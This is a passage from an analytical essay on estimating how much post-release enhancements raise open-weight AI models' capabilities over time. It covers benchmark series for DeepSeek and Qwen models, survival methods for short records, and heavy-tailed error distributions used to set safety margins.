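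The last row is for a model built on somewhat different weights. According to DeepSeek's model card, the company first trained the V3 base on another 839 billion tokens of text, about 6% of the original 14.8 trillion. DeepSeek also made all five versions itself, so the series shows what a well-funded laboratory got out of the base rather than what hobbyists did.

The jump in mathematics came with little gain in autonomous work. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reported that the original V3 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take human experts 30 minutes. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reported 35 minutes for R1 and noted that the model sometimes struggled to call functions correctly.

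Later versions did much better at such tasks. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published scores for three of the versions in December 2025. They are useful because one evaluator ran all the tests:

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
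| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |

Over the seven months from R1 to V3.1, the scores for repairing software and for hacking challenges more than doubled. The best result on the science questions stopped rising after four months, and the knowledge score barely changed. One base model therefore has a separate gain curve for each kind of task, and a plateau in mathematics is poor evidence of a plateau in hacking.

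Scores from different evaluators can't be joined into one curve. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's figures are 49.2 for R1 and 57.6 for R1-0528, a gain of 8 points, while CAISI found a gain of 19. Starting from DeepSeek's R1 score and ending with CAISI's score for R1-0528 would give a loss of 5 points. Starting from CAISI's R1 score and ending with DeepSeek's score for R1-0528 would give a gain of 32.

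Outsiders produced a similar series from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which came out in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek published a version trained on R1's written-out reasoning. In May 2025, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reported that this version scored 59.0 on the 2025 AIME, and 73.3 after Skywork trained it further. The same month, Ji, Tian and colleagues (2025) reported in *AM-Thinking-v1* that their own model, also built on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 74.4, averaged over 64 answers per question. They worked at Beike, a Chinese property platform, and trained only on publicly available questions, excluding the AIME questions.

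That is a gain of about 15 points between the fourth month and the eighth. But the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives DeepSeek's version a score of 49.6 on the same test, which makes the gain 25 points. Progress on this generation of models continued after the eighth month, with AgentMath reaching 79.8% on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B fifteen months after release.

### Four shapes for the curve

To extrapolate past the last measurement, analysts have to assume a shape for the curve of gain over time. A straight line would fit a steady supply of new methods whose effects add up. A logarithmic curve would fit a search in which each improvement takes longer to find than the last. A saturating curve approaches a limit set by the base model. A stepwise curve stays flat until someone invents a method that works, then jumps.

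Suppose a model scores 20% at release and gains 1.0 in log-odds over the first year, which takes it to 40%. These three smooth curves all pass through that point:

- linear: G = h/12
- logarithmic: G = 0.62 × ln(1 + h/3)
- saturating: G = 1.16 × (1 − e^(−h/6))

| Months since release | Linear | Logarithmic | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 29% | 33% | 34% |
| 12 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 24 | 65% | 49% | 44% |
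| 60 | 97% | 62% | 44% |

At six months the curves differ by at most five percentage points, about one standard error on a test with 100 questions. After five years they range from 44% to 97%. A year of data on one model isn't enough to tell which curve is right.

The stepwise curve needs different treatment because its future gains depend on chance. Suppose that jumps of 1.0 arrive at random, once a year on average, and that one arrived in the first year. There is then a 37% chance of no further jump in the second year, which would leave the model's score at 40%, and a 26% chance of two or more, which would raise it to at least 83%. Averaging many such models gives a smooth curve that describes none of them, so a margin for 24 months has to come from the spread of the gains at 24 months, not from the average curve.

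DeepSeek's series looks stepwise, with jumps in January and May 2025. But five versions are too few to rule out the other shapes, and releasing a new version every few months produces steps even if the underlying progress is smooth.

### Models with short follow-up

Most models in any current record are young. The 24-month gain of a model released six months ago, for example, can't be measured yet. Statisticians call this right-censoring. Averaging whatever gains are available at each age can change the shape of the curve.

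Another example with invented numbers has three equally large groups of models, and every model improves at a constant rate. The oldest group came out 24 months ago and gains 0.5 points a month. The middle group came out 12 months ago and gains 1 point a month, and the newest came out 6 months ago and gains 1.5 points a month.

| Group | Gain at 6 months | Gain at 12 months | Gain at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
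| Released 24 months ago | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Released 12 months ago | 6 | 12 | not yet known |
| Released 6 months ago | 9 | not yet known | not yet known |
| Average of what is available | 6 | 9 | 12 |

The averages rise by 3 points each time the age doubles, which is exactly a logarithmic curve. The curve flattens because the newer models, which gain faster, drop out of the average at higher ages. No model in the record has slowed down, but an analyst would conclude from the averages that gains slow with age. If every group kept up its pace, the true average at 24 months would be 24 points, twice the figure in the table.

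If the rates are reversed, so that the oldest models gain fastest, the same averaging gives 6, 15 and 36 points, which falsely suggests that gains accelerate. If the oldest group in the original example gained only 0.2 points a month, the average would fall from 7.2 points at 12 months to 4.8 at 24 months. That error is at least easy to recognise, because no single model's curve can fall.

An older model's record of gains can also be cut short because people stop working on it. Scher, writing on an AI safety forum, estimates that developers spend a little under a year on each base model and only a few months on each flagship post-trained version, because better and cheaper models soon replace them. The tasks that people care about also change every couple of years. If a model's gains level off after twelve months, the model may therefore have reached its limit, or people may only have moved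 on to its successor. The only way to tell is to have somebody work on the old model again.

### Fixed follow-up dates and survival curves

The simplest remedy is to choose the horizons in advance, say 6, 12 and 24 months, and to calculate the margin at each horizon only from releases that are at least that old. Every such release has to count, whether or not anyone improved it. This avoids mixing ages but leaves few cases at the long horizons. In the example above, only the oldest group, which gained slowly, would supply a 24-month figure.

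Adding up increments uses more of the data. The average gain in the first six months is 6 points across all three groups. The average gain in the next six months is 4.5 points across the two older groups, and the oldest group gained 6 points in its second year. The sum is 16.5 points, which is closer to 24 than the naive 12 but still too low, because the method assumes that the new models will gain no faster in their second year than the old ones did.

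For a safety decision it may be enough to ask when a model first crosses a threshold, such as a score at which it would help novices with dangerous laboratory work. Survival methods from medicine answer that question and make use of models with short follow-up. The usual one, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies together the shares of models that get past each crossing date without crossing:

share still below the threshold = product of (1 − crossings / models still below the threshold and under observation)

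Suppose a record has twelve models, four of them followed for 6 months, four for 12 and four for 24. Six models cross the threshold, at the following times:

| Month of crossing | Models below the threshold and under observation | Estimated share still below afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 92% |
| 4 | 11 | 83% |
| 5 | 10 | 75% |
| 9 | 6 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 18 | 2 | 25% |

By a simple count, half the models crossed. The survival estimate of the share that cross by 24 months is higher, at 75%, because it accounts for models whose follow-up ended too early to show whether they would cross. The last step in the estimate is based on only two models, and the 75% figure has a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

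The estimate is valid only if the models that drop out of observation would have behaved like those that remain. This assumption fails if newer models are easier to improve or if people abandon the models that look least promising. The crossing dates are upper limits, since someone may have reached the threshold earlier without publishing.

### Age, date and generation

Even with complete follow-up, a gain curve combines three effects. A model may improve because people have had longer to work on it (age), because better methods have appeared (calendar date), or because its generation was easier to improve from the start (release date). These effects can't all be separated, because age equals calendar date minus release date.

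Suppose the gain is

α × age + β × date + γ × release date

If we add any number c to α and γ and subtract it from β, the total changes by c × (age − date + release date), which is always zero. No amount of data can therefore distinguish the new values from the original ones.

For example, α = 1 with β = γ = 0 means that every model gains a point each month after its release. With α = 0, β = 1 and γ = −1, new methods lift all existing models by a point a month, and each month's new release has one point less to gain because its developer has already used the methods known by then. Both accounts fit the same scores exactly and give the same forecast as long as the trends continue. If developers stopped inventing new methods tomorrow, the first account would predict another 12 points over the next year and the second would predict none.

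Sudden jumps are easier to attribute than steady trends. If models of different ages all improve in the same month, the cause is probably a new method. Reasoning training, which spread from late 2024, comes close to such a case. DeepSeek's release of 20 January 2025 included R1 and several older open-weight models trained on R1's reasoning:

| Base model | Age in January 2025 | Test | Before | After |
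|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | under 1 month | AIME 2024 | 39.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 months | AIME 2025 | 13.6 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 months | AIME 2025 | 2.7 | 27.8 |

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* reports the scores in the last two rows, so the same evaluator measured the before and after scores. The three models had little in common except the date, and all three gained at least 25 points.

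In a record sorted by age, these gains would appear at one, four and six months and look like gradual growth. They would also be a poor guide to the later gains of a model released in 2026 with reasoning training from the start. That model has already had the jump from reasoning training, and its later gains depend on whether a new method of similar power appears.

PostTrainBench offers a way to separate the influences by controlling one of them. The benchmark gives an AI agent a fixed base model and limited resources, and scores the agent by how well the model performs after the agent has trained it. *RSI-Prime* (2026) uses it with Qwen3-4B-Base, which scores 15.49 overall before any training. Testers could repeat this every six months with the best agents available, starting each agent from the untouched base with the same budget. Later increases would then come mostly from better methods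 rather than from work accumulated on that model. Running the same agents on several base models from different years would show how much the base model's generation matters.

Such a series would still need careful interpretation. The untrained model scores 13.39% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of the first gain presumably comes just from learning the expected answer format. The training data in *RSI-Prime* also overlap with one of the benchmark's coding tests.

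### An early attempt to forecast the gains

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how fast such gains accumulate. They did this for the risk assessments of SaferAI, a non-profit, and had in mind models whose weights are published or stolen. They present the work as context for future experiments and warn that it involves guesswork.

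They started from the compute-equivalent gains collected by Davidson and colleagues, added some newer techniques, and counted only enhancements that cost at most 10% of the original training and at most 100 times the usual computation per answer. The calculation had four steps:

1. Scale each gain down to what it might be on an "average task". If a technique helped with only one of five kinds of task, they gave it roughly a fifth of its value.
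2. Combine techniques of the same type, such as tools or scaffolds, with an exponent for how well they work together. For instance, they estimated a factor of 9 for earlier tools and 7 for Toolformer. With an exponent of 0.3 for their overlap, the total was 9 × 7^0.3, or 16.
3. Sort the five types from the largest total to the smallest and multiply them, raising the second to the power M, the third to M², and so on. They chose M = 0.6.
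4. Repeat this for each date on which a new technique appeared, and fit a line to the logarithm of the total.

The line rose by one order of magnitude a year, equivalent to ten times more training computation every year. The result depends heavily on M, which they call arbitrary. The last column below applies their formula to their own totals for October 2023, starting from a model with no enhancements at all:

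| M | Growth per year | Total by October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4-fold | 1,200-fold |
| 0.45 | 6-fold | 5,700-fold |
| 0.6 | 10-fold | 46,000-fold |
| 0.8 | 40-fold | 2.4-million-fold |

The higher totals are hard to believe for any single model. Lifland and colleagues argue that no enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which limits GPT-2's gain on that task to less than 10,000-fold. They expect diminishing returns on any fixed model but could not observe them, partly because researchers keep applying new techniques to newer and larger models.

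This is also why the slope is not a gain curve. It follows the dates at which techniques appeared, while the underlying models kept changing. The appendix has some scores for a fixed model, though a closed one. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% alone, 56.9% with a scaffold from October 2022, 68.1% with one from March 2023 and 86.9% with one from October 2023. The last used about 168 times as much computation as a single answer, so the increase reflects more computation as well as better methods. GPT-4's unaided score is uncertain, because four papers reported it as 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. With the October 2023 scaffold it reached 94.4%, a gain of 7 to 27 points.

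Lifland and colleagues concluded that the data were insufficient and that the obvious next step was to run experiments on fixed base models. They also tentatively recommended tracking raw performance instead of compute-equivalent gain. That judgement still seems right, and their rate of tenfold a year is best treated as a guess, uncertain by at least a factor of four in either direction.

### A method from economics for short records

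Economic forecasters also have too few past errors at each horizon. Institutions publish forecasts of a year's growth on many dates, and a forecast made in September is more accurate for the current year than for the next. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, collected 1,307 errors in forecasts of German growth from 1991 to 2022. These were spread over 525 horizons of up to two years, an average of 2.5 errors per horizon.

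Their solution is to pool all the horizons and make the spread of the errors a smooth function of the horizon h. In the simplest version the errors are normal, with the standard deviation

σ(h) = θ₁ / (1 + exp(−(h − θ₂)/θ₃))

This S-shaped curve can only rise, and it levels off at θ₁. The spread reaches half its maximum at the horizon θ₂, and θ₃ sets how gradually it rises. Estimating only these three numbers and the average error makes better use of a short record, because errors at 11 and 13 months also help to determine the spread at 12 months.

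A second version drops the normal shape. It assumes only that errors are equally likely in both directions and that their absolute size tends to grow with the horizon. A third, more flexible version drops the symmetry as well. Krüger and Plett tested all three by leaving out each year in turn and predicting its errors from the other years. The intervals were supposed to contain 80% of outcomes:

| Data | Past errors | Normal | Symmetric | Flexible |
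|---|---|---|---|---|
| German growth | 1,307 | 79.1% | 79.3% | 78.4% |
| US growth | 320 | 76.6% | 79.1% | 75.3% |
| US inflation | 320 | 78.4% | 78.8% | 72.2% |

The two versions with stronger assumptions did at least as well as the flexible one on all three data sets. They also did better than the US forecasters' own stated uncertainty ranges, which contained 86% of outcomes only because they were much wider. For German growth, the estimated uncertainty of a forecast made in mid-September was about ±0.3 percentage points for the current year and ±2 for the next.

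The method failed when one event affected every forecast at once. Many of the errors for growth in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, fell far outside intervals fitted to the other years. The errors also contain less information than their number suggests, because ten institutions forecasting the same 32 years are mostly surprised by the same events. Similarly, fifty open-weight models released in 2024 provide much less evidence than fifty independent cases, because reasoning training arrived at about the same time for all of them.

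Part of the method is better justified for AI than for economic growth. If the estimate for a model stays fixed, its forecast error at 12 months cannot be smaller than at 6 months, because realised capability never falls. In a fixed set of models, every quantile of the errors must therefore rise or stay level as the horizon lengthens. Krüger and Plett had to assume something similar for economic growth, but for released weights it follows from the definition of realised capability.

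Two features need changing. The typical error in their data hardly depended on the horizon, so they could use a single average. With AI models, the average error grows along with the spread, so a symmetric interval around a constant would be too low at long horizons. The levelling-off is also much harder to justify. Growth in a given year varies within a limited range, so a forecast made three years ahead is hardly worse than one made two years ahead. Apart from the test's maximum score, no comparable limit is known on what people will eventually get out of a set of weights. An analyst who fits a curve with a plateau to 24 months of data should therefore also publish a second bound that keeps rising, and state the date after which neither bound is based on observations.

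## How heavy are the tails, and can a short record show it?

The margin at a given horizon depends on how often very large errors occur, however errors grow over time. Under a normal distribution, an error lies more than four standard deviations above the average about once in 32,000 cases. A heavy-tailed distribution can produce an error that large every few hundred cases, and a strict margin has to allow for such errors.

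No record of AI forecast errors is long enough to show which kind of distribution they follow. Physicists, demographers and energy forecasters have longer records, so the evidence on shape has to come from them. How much of that evidence applies to AI is a separate question.

### Errors measured against stated uncertainty

The best-documented precedent is a series of studies from Harvard University's physics department. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, checked old measurements and forecasts against values that became known later. He divided each error by the uncertainty that the original authors had stated:

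x = (a − A)/Δ

The normalized error is x = (a − A)/Δ, where a is the true value, A is the old estimate and Δ is its stated standard deviation. For example, physicists in 1961 gave the electron's mass as 0.510976 ± 0.000007 MeV. The 1990 value was 0.510999 MeV, so x was 3.3.

The physical data were 340 pairs of old and new measurements from particle and nuclear physics, in which the new uncertainty was at most a quarter of the old one. If the errors were normally distributed, 5% of the old values would be more than two standard deviations off. The actual share was 15 to 30%, depending on the data set. About 5% were more than four standard deviations off, roughly 700 times the rate expected under a normal distribution.

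The forecasts were United Nations population projections, made in 1972 for 1985, and US government energy projections for 1990. Both gave low, medium and high figures without a stated probability. Shlyakhter treated the range from low to high as a 68% interval and half its width as the standard deviation. This favored the forecasters, because treating the range as a 95% interval would have doubled every x. The forecasts still did worse than the measurements. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) covered over 170 sectors of the US economy and found that a normal distribution fit the extreme outcomes poorly. A triangular distribution, which some analysts use for scenarios, did even worse because it gives zero probability to outcomes beyond its end points.

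Overconfidence persisted as knowledge improved. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, followed successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime and found that the errors and the stated uncertainties both shrank over the years, so x did not shrink. The energy forecasts of 1987 were somewhat closer to the 1990 outcome than those of 1983, but their ranges were also narrower.

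### How an uncertain spread makes a heavy tail

Pooling normally distributed errors can produce a heavy tail when their spreads differ. Suppose half the errors in a record come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and half from one with a standard deviation of 3. The pooled standard deviation is 2.24. A normal distribution with that standard deviation would have 0.035% of errors beyond ±8. The mixture has 0.38% there, eleven times as many, and nearly all of them come from the wider distribution.

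Shlyakhter let the spread vary continuously. Let the true standard deviation be t times the stated one, and let t vary from case to case with density f(t). For a given t, x is normal with standard deviation t, so over all cases

p(x) = ∫ f(t) × 1/(t√(2π)) × exp(−x²/(2t²)) dt

Because experts are mostly overconfident, he assumed that t is never below 1 and falls off above 1 like half of a normal curve:

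f(t) = √(2/π) × (1/u) × exp(−(t − 1)²/(2u²)) for t > 1

The parameter u measures how unreliable the stated uncertainties are. When u is 0, every stated uncertainty is right and x is normal. For larger u, the tail follows in three steps:

1. When t is large, f(t) falls off like exp(−t²/(2u²)), so the integrand contains the factor exp(−t²/(2u²) − x²/(2t²)).
2. This factor is largest where t/u² = x²/t³, which gives t² = u|x|.
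3. At that point both terms in the exponent equal −|x|/(2u), so the factor is exp(−|x|/u).

The tail therefore falls exponentially, as exp(−|x|/u), not as exp(−x²/2). When u is at least 1 and |x| is at least 3, Shlyakhter's quick estimate for the probability of a larger error in either direction is about exp(−|x|/(0.7u + 0.6)).

A u of about 1 fitted the physical measurements, and a u of about 3 fitted the population and energy projections. According to Shlyakhter and Kammen's *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, a 95% interval must be 1.9 times as wide when u is 1 and 4.1 times as wide when u is 3. Their example is a projection of 58.9 million for the population of France in 2005, with a range of about 58.0 to 59.7 million. If that range was meant as a 95% interval, the corrected interval for a u of 3 is 55.2 to 62.1 million.

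Suppose an AI developer expected a model to reach 50 points after a year of enhancement, give or take 5. The one-sided 95% upper bound would be 58 if the errors were normal, about 65 with a u of 1, and about 81 with a u of 3.

Nobody can estimate u for AI, because that requires forecasts with stated ranges, and developers hardly ever publish forecasts at all. But the mechanism very likely still applies. Some open-weight models attract thousands of fine-tunes and others almost none, and some came out just before a powerful new training method. A record that pools these models mixes narrow and wide distributions, whether or not anyone stated an uncertainty.

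### The cases Shlyakhter left out

All these fits exclude the largest errors:

| Data | Cases before exclusion | Excluded | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population projections | 164 countries | 31 with errors of more than 10 standard deviations | 19% |
| Energy projections made in 1983 | 182 sectors | 47 with more than 100 | 26% |
| Energy projections made in 1985 | 185 sectors | 50 with more than 100 | 27% |
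| Energy projections made in 1987 | 177 sectors | 47 with more than 100 | 27% |

He also dropped physical measurements that were more than 10 standard deviations off. (For the population data, *An Improved Framework* gives the number of countries kept as 114, while his other papers give 133.)

The exclusions make the fitted tails much too light for the full data. With a u of 3, about 2.5% of errors should exceed 10 standard deviations, but the errors for 19% of the countries did. The corrected 95% interval extends 8.2 standard deviations either way, so it missed those countries too and contained at most 133 of the 164 outcomes, or 81%.

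The energy exclusions are harder to interpret, because some of the excluded errors may have been modest in absolute terms. When the low and high projections for a sector nearly coincide, even an ordinary error is many times the stated range. Measuring AI forecast errors in log-odds or logarithms of computation avoids this problem, because this doesn't involve dividing by a stated range.

Shlyakhter made the exclusions because the 31 countries included cases of unexpected migration, often by war refugees, and of politically motivated census figures. *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors* treats such cases as the use of a wrong model, rather than a wrong parameter in a sound one. Excluding them makes sense in a study of parameters, but it would be a serious mistake when setting a safety margin for AI. A training method that no forecaster had in mind would also make the forecasting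 model wrong, and such methods are the main thing the margin has to cover.

The exponential shape has limited support even in the data he kept. A formal test on the physical measurements rejected it unless he left out everything beyond four standard deviations.

A much larger study without such exclusions found heavier tails. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. The differences between measurements of the same quantity fitted a Student t distribution, usually with about two or three degrees of freedom, so the tail falls as a power of the difference rather than exponentially. In comparisons between laboratories, 12% of pairs disagreed by more than five standard deviations, against 0.00006% under a normal distribution. Bailey points out that every earlier study reporting exponential tails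 in nuclear and particle physics, including Shlyakhter's, had left out some measurements, and that the largest of these studies had rejected a fifth of its data.

Both results come from the same derivation. If the spread t follows a half-normal distribution, the tail is exponential. If t² follows a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution, which makes very large spreads more likely, the resulting distribution is a Student t. Bailey also rejected publication bias as an explanation for the tails, because if errors were normal, journals would have to turn down millions of studies for each false five-sigma result they published.

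### What each shape needs from the data

The simplest choice is a normal distribution for the logarithms, which makes the multipliers **lognormal**. It needs only a mean and a standard deviation, so the assumed shape, rather than the data, determines how often extreme errors occur. Fitting a lognormal to the logarithmic errors themselves would give a heavier upper tail, but a lognormal allows only positive values, and the invented record includes a zero and a −0.1.

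The **Student t** distribution adds a third number, the degrees of freedom ν. Far from the centre, the probability of an error larger than x falls as 1/x^ν, so with ν = 3, doubling x divides the probability by eight. As ν grows, the distribution approaches the normal.

Estimating ν and the scale together can fail because, as Cheng, Wang and Yang (2018) explain in *Forecast Combination Under Heavy-Tailed Errors*, the likelihood can grow without limit as the scale shrinks to zero. In the invented record, two errors are exactly 0.1, so if ν is below 0.2, the likelihood of a distribution centred there grows without limit as it narrows. Cheng and colleagues instead fix ν at a few values, estimate the scale for each, and weight the results by how well each has predicted so far. They find that the values 1, 3 and 5 work well when the evidence for heavy tails is strong.

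A **generalised Pareto** distribution describes only the errors above a threshold T:

P(error > T + y, given error > T) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

β sets the scale. If ξ is positive, the tail falls as a power. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/β). If ξ is negative, the tail ends at T + β/|ξ|. The fit makes no assumption about ordinary errors, which is attractive, but it also gets no help from them. With a threshold of 0.4, the twelve-error record has three usable cases for two parameters. Choosing how many of the largest cases to use is difficult even with long records, and *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (2010) describes it as "a daunting problem" for a closely related estimator.

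The choice of shape hardly matters for moderate bounds but matters enormously for strict ones. The table uses a centre and scale of 0.25 in base-10 logarithms, close to the best-fitting t distribution for the invented record, and converts the bounds into factors of training computation:

| Bound | Normal, scale 0.25 | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 0.25 | Normal with the t's standard deviation (0.43) |
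|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 6.8 | 24 | 18 |
| 99.9% | 10.5 | about 640 | 39 |

The first two columns differ partly because a t distribution has a larger standard deviation than a normal with the same scale. The last column removes that effect. The normal then gives the higher bound at 95%, and the two are close at 99%. The heavy tail matters most at 99.9%, where the t gives a bound 16 times as large.

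### When the average multiplier is infinite

If X is the error in base-10 logarithms, the multiplier is 10^X, and its average is

∫ 10^x p(x) dx

For a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, p(x) eventually falls as 1/x⁴, while 10^x grows tenfold with every unit of x. Their product grows without limit, so the average of 10^x is infinite. The same is true for any finite number of degrees of freedom, because an exponential grows faster than any power of x. For the normal distribution in the table, the average is 2.1.

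An exponential tail falls between these cases. If the probability of a logarithmic error larger than x falls off as exp(−x/b), the average multiplier is finite only when b is below 0.43. In the invented record, the three logarithmic errors above 0.4 exceed that threshold by an average of 0.57. Using 0.57 as the estimate of b implies an infinite average multiplier. Without the largest error, the estimate falls to 0.25, which implies a finite average.

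Economists have argued about the same integral. Weitzman (2008) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that uncertainty about a model's parameters fattens the tails of its predictions, even after Bayesian learning from data. Under his assumptions, people would pay an effectively unlimited amount to insure against catastrophic warming. McKitrick replied in *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem* that this result comes from a mathematical curiosity. The price of the insurance takes the form of a t distribution's moment generating function, which is undefined, and the average of 10^X is the same function.

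Weitzman's first point applies even if an analyst is certain that errors in AI forecasts are normally distributed. Twelve cases leave the mean and standard deviation uncertain. Under a standard uninformative prior, the prediction for the next error therefore follows a t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom. This raises the 95%, 99% and 99.9% margins for the invented record from factors of 13, 27 and 60 to factors of 17, 45 and 190.

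McKitrick's point suggests stating a margin as a quantile, such as "a factor of 24 with 99% probability", because a quantile is finite for every distribution, even when the average doesn't exist. A cost-benefit analysis that multiplies harm by the expected multiplier may have no answer, and this problem can't be detected from the average of a short record, because any finite list of numbers has an average.

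### One case out of twelve

The normal 95% margin for the invented record, calculated earlier as a factor of 12, is 13 with the usual small-sample formula for the standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. Removing the largest error, 1.6, lowers the margin to 4.6. The next table makes the same comparison for two other fits, again as factors of training computation. The exponential tail is the generalised Pareto with ξ fixed at zero, because three cases are too few to estimate ξ.

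| Fit | 95%, all twelve | 95%, without the largest | 99%, all twelve | 99%, without the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13 | 4.6 | 27 | 6.9 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 6.1 | 4.4 | 20 | 11 |
| Exponential tail above 0.4 | 21 | 5.3 | 170 | 13 |

The t distribution is the most stable because occasional values like the 1.6 are expected under it, so the 1.6 widens its scale only a little. Fitting a normal distribution to the 1.6 requires widening the whole distribution. The exponential tail changes most because it is fitted to only three cases, including the 1.6.

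The t distribution gives a stable fit, but not necessarily a safe margin. Its 95% margin, 6.1, is less than half the normal distribution's, and two of the twelve recorded errors exceed it. The t distribution is symmetrical, while the record has a long upper tail and almost no lower one, so the small errors reduce the fitted scale. Shlyakhter likewise found that separate exponential curves for positive and negative errors fitted the physical data better. For AI, where most errors should be positive, the upper tail needs its own fit, which halves an already short record.

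The evidence for a heavy tail also depends on that one case. With all twelve errors, the best-fitting t distribution makes the data about eight times as likely as the best-fitting normal does. Without the largest error, the ratio falls to 0.9, so the two distributions fit about equally well.

### How many cases would tell the shapes apart?

A heavy tail is easier to detect than to rule out. If errors follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, about 15 cases are enough, on average, to favour it over the best-fitting normal by 20 to 1. Most of that evidence comes from rare large errors, so many records of 15 cases will contain almost none of it. If the errors are normal, it takes roughly 70 cases, on average, to favour the normal over the t distribution by the same odds. A dozen errors with no large ones among them are therefore very weak evidence for a light tail.

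Telling an exponential tail from a power tail takes far more data. Heyde and Kou (2004), in *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions*, conclude that the distinction is surprisingly difficult to make with popular methods and needs particularly large samples. For example, the t distribution from the comparison above can be matched to a double-exponential distribution with the same centre and the same 95% bound, a factor of 6.9. The 99% bounds are then 24 for the t and 18 for the double-exponential, but the 99.9% bounds are about 640 and 69.

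One could distinguish the double-exponential distribution from the t by counting errors above a factor of 69. In 1,000 releases, the double-exponential would produce one such error on average and the t about four. An analyst who chose the t after seeing four or more would be wrong 2% of the time if the tail were exponential, but would recognise a power-law tail only a little over half the time. Nobody will have 1,000 releases with written estimates and a year of follow-up, so no AI record can settle by itself which distribution is right.

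### Borrowing a tail from other fields

The alternative is to take the shape of the distribution from fields with longer records, and only its centre and scale from AI. Bailey's two to three degrees of freedom are an obvious starting point. His lightest tail, with about ten degrees of freedom, came from a few leading national laboratories comparing physical standards such as length and mass. These laboratories share methods and check one another regularly. When the same laboratories analysed chemical samples, the figure was about two. AI evaluation seems more like the chemical analyses, because its tests and scoring rules keep changing.

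The analogy is loose. Bailey compared measurements with each other, relative to their stated uncertainties, while an AI forecast error is the difference between a prediction and the best of many later attempts. Both fields have heavy tails for the same reason, which is that the spread varies from case to case and forecasters underestimate it. That justifies giving heavy tails substantial weight, but not treating three degrees of freedom as a measured value for AI.

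When there are too few data to identify the tail, Cheng and colleagues combine the normal, double-exponential and t distributions instead of choosing one. A small weight on the distribution with the heaviest tail can determine the strict bounds. With 90% on the normal distribution from the comparison above and 10% on the t with the same scale, the 99.9% bound is a factor of 24, compared with 10.5 for the normal alone. With equal weights, it is about 180. The 95% bound depends little on the weights because it always lies between 4.6 and 6.9.

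A borrowed tail shape can reasonably support a 95% margin, and perhaps a 99% margin if the analyst shows how much that margin depends on the weights. The prior would almost entirely determine a 99.9% margin.

### Must the tail end somewhere?

A factor of 640 looks absurd. One could object that a distribution with an endless tail must be wrong, because every test has a maximum score and a model's pretraining limits how much later enhancement can add. Lifland and colleagues, for example, cap GPT-2's gain in competitive programming at 10,000-fold.

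It is wrong, strictly speaking, but a distant limit changes little. This table cuts off the t distribution (centre and scale 0.25, three degrees of freedom) at various multipliers and rescales the rest so that the probabilities add up to one:

| Largest possible multiplier | 99% bound | 99.9% bound | Average multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 24 | about 640 | infinite |
| 10,000 | 24 | 370 | 4.8 |
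| 1,000 | 23 | 220 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 19 | 68 | 2.7 |

Even a limit of 100 lowers the 99% bound only from 24 to 19. The 99.9% bound and the average depend strongly on the limit, so an analyst who sets a limit to make the average finite is in effect choosing the average. With a limit of one million, for example, the average would be about 34.

*Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* calls truncation soft when the limit is so far out that a sample of the available size would hardly ever reach it. Sums of the observations then behave as if there were no limit. Truncation is hard when many observations would have passed the limit, and much of the heavy-tailed behaviour then disappears. With twelve cases from this t distribution, the expected number above 1,000 is about 0.01, so the truncation is very soft. The paper's tests for telling the two apart rely on large samples, and in practice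 nobody observes the limit.

Many of the measured quantities in Bailey's data were fractions between 0 and 1, so he simulated measurements with and without the obvious bounds to check their effect. The largest effect on the fitted degrees of freedom was about 0.1, and allowing for the bounds made the underlying tails slightly heavier.

A test's maximum score limits what the test can measure but not how capable an AI model can become, so an upper bound of 100% is always correct but gives a regulator no useful information. Pretraining does limit a model's capability, but anyone with enough computation can raise that limit by pretraining published weights further, as DeepSeek did for V3.1.

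A cut-off is still worth using when an analyst can defend it. Shlyakhter recommends truncating and rescaling the distribution when an outside constraint is sharp, and treating a vague constraint as one more source of uncertainty. A claim such as "no enhancement of this model could be worth more than a factor of 100" is vague. An analyst who gives it a 70% chance of being true, and otherwise sets no limit, should average the exceedance probabilities of the truncated and untruncated distributions, with weights of 70% and 30%, instead of cutting off the tail at 100.

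## Do errors on past releases predict errors on later ones?

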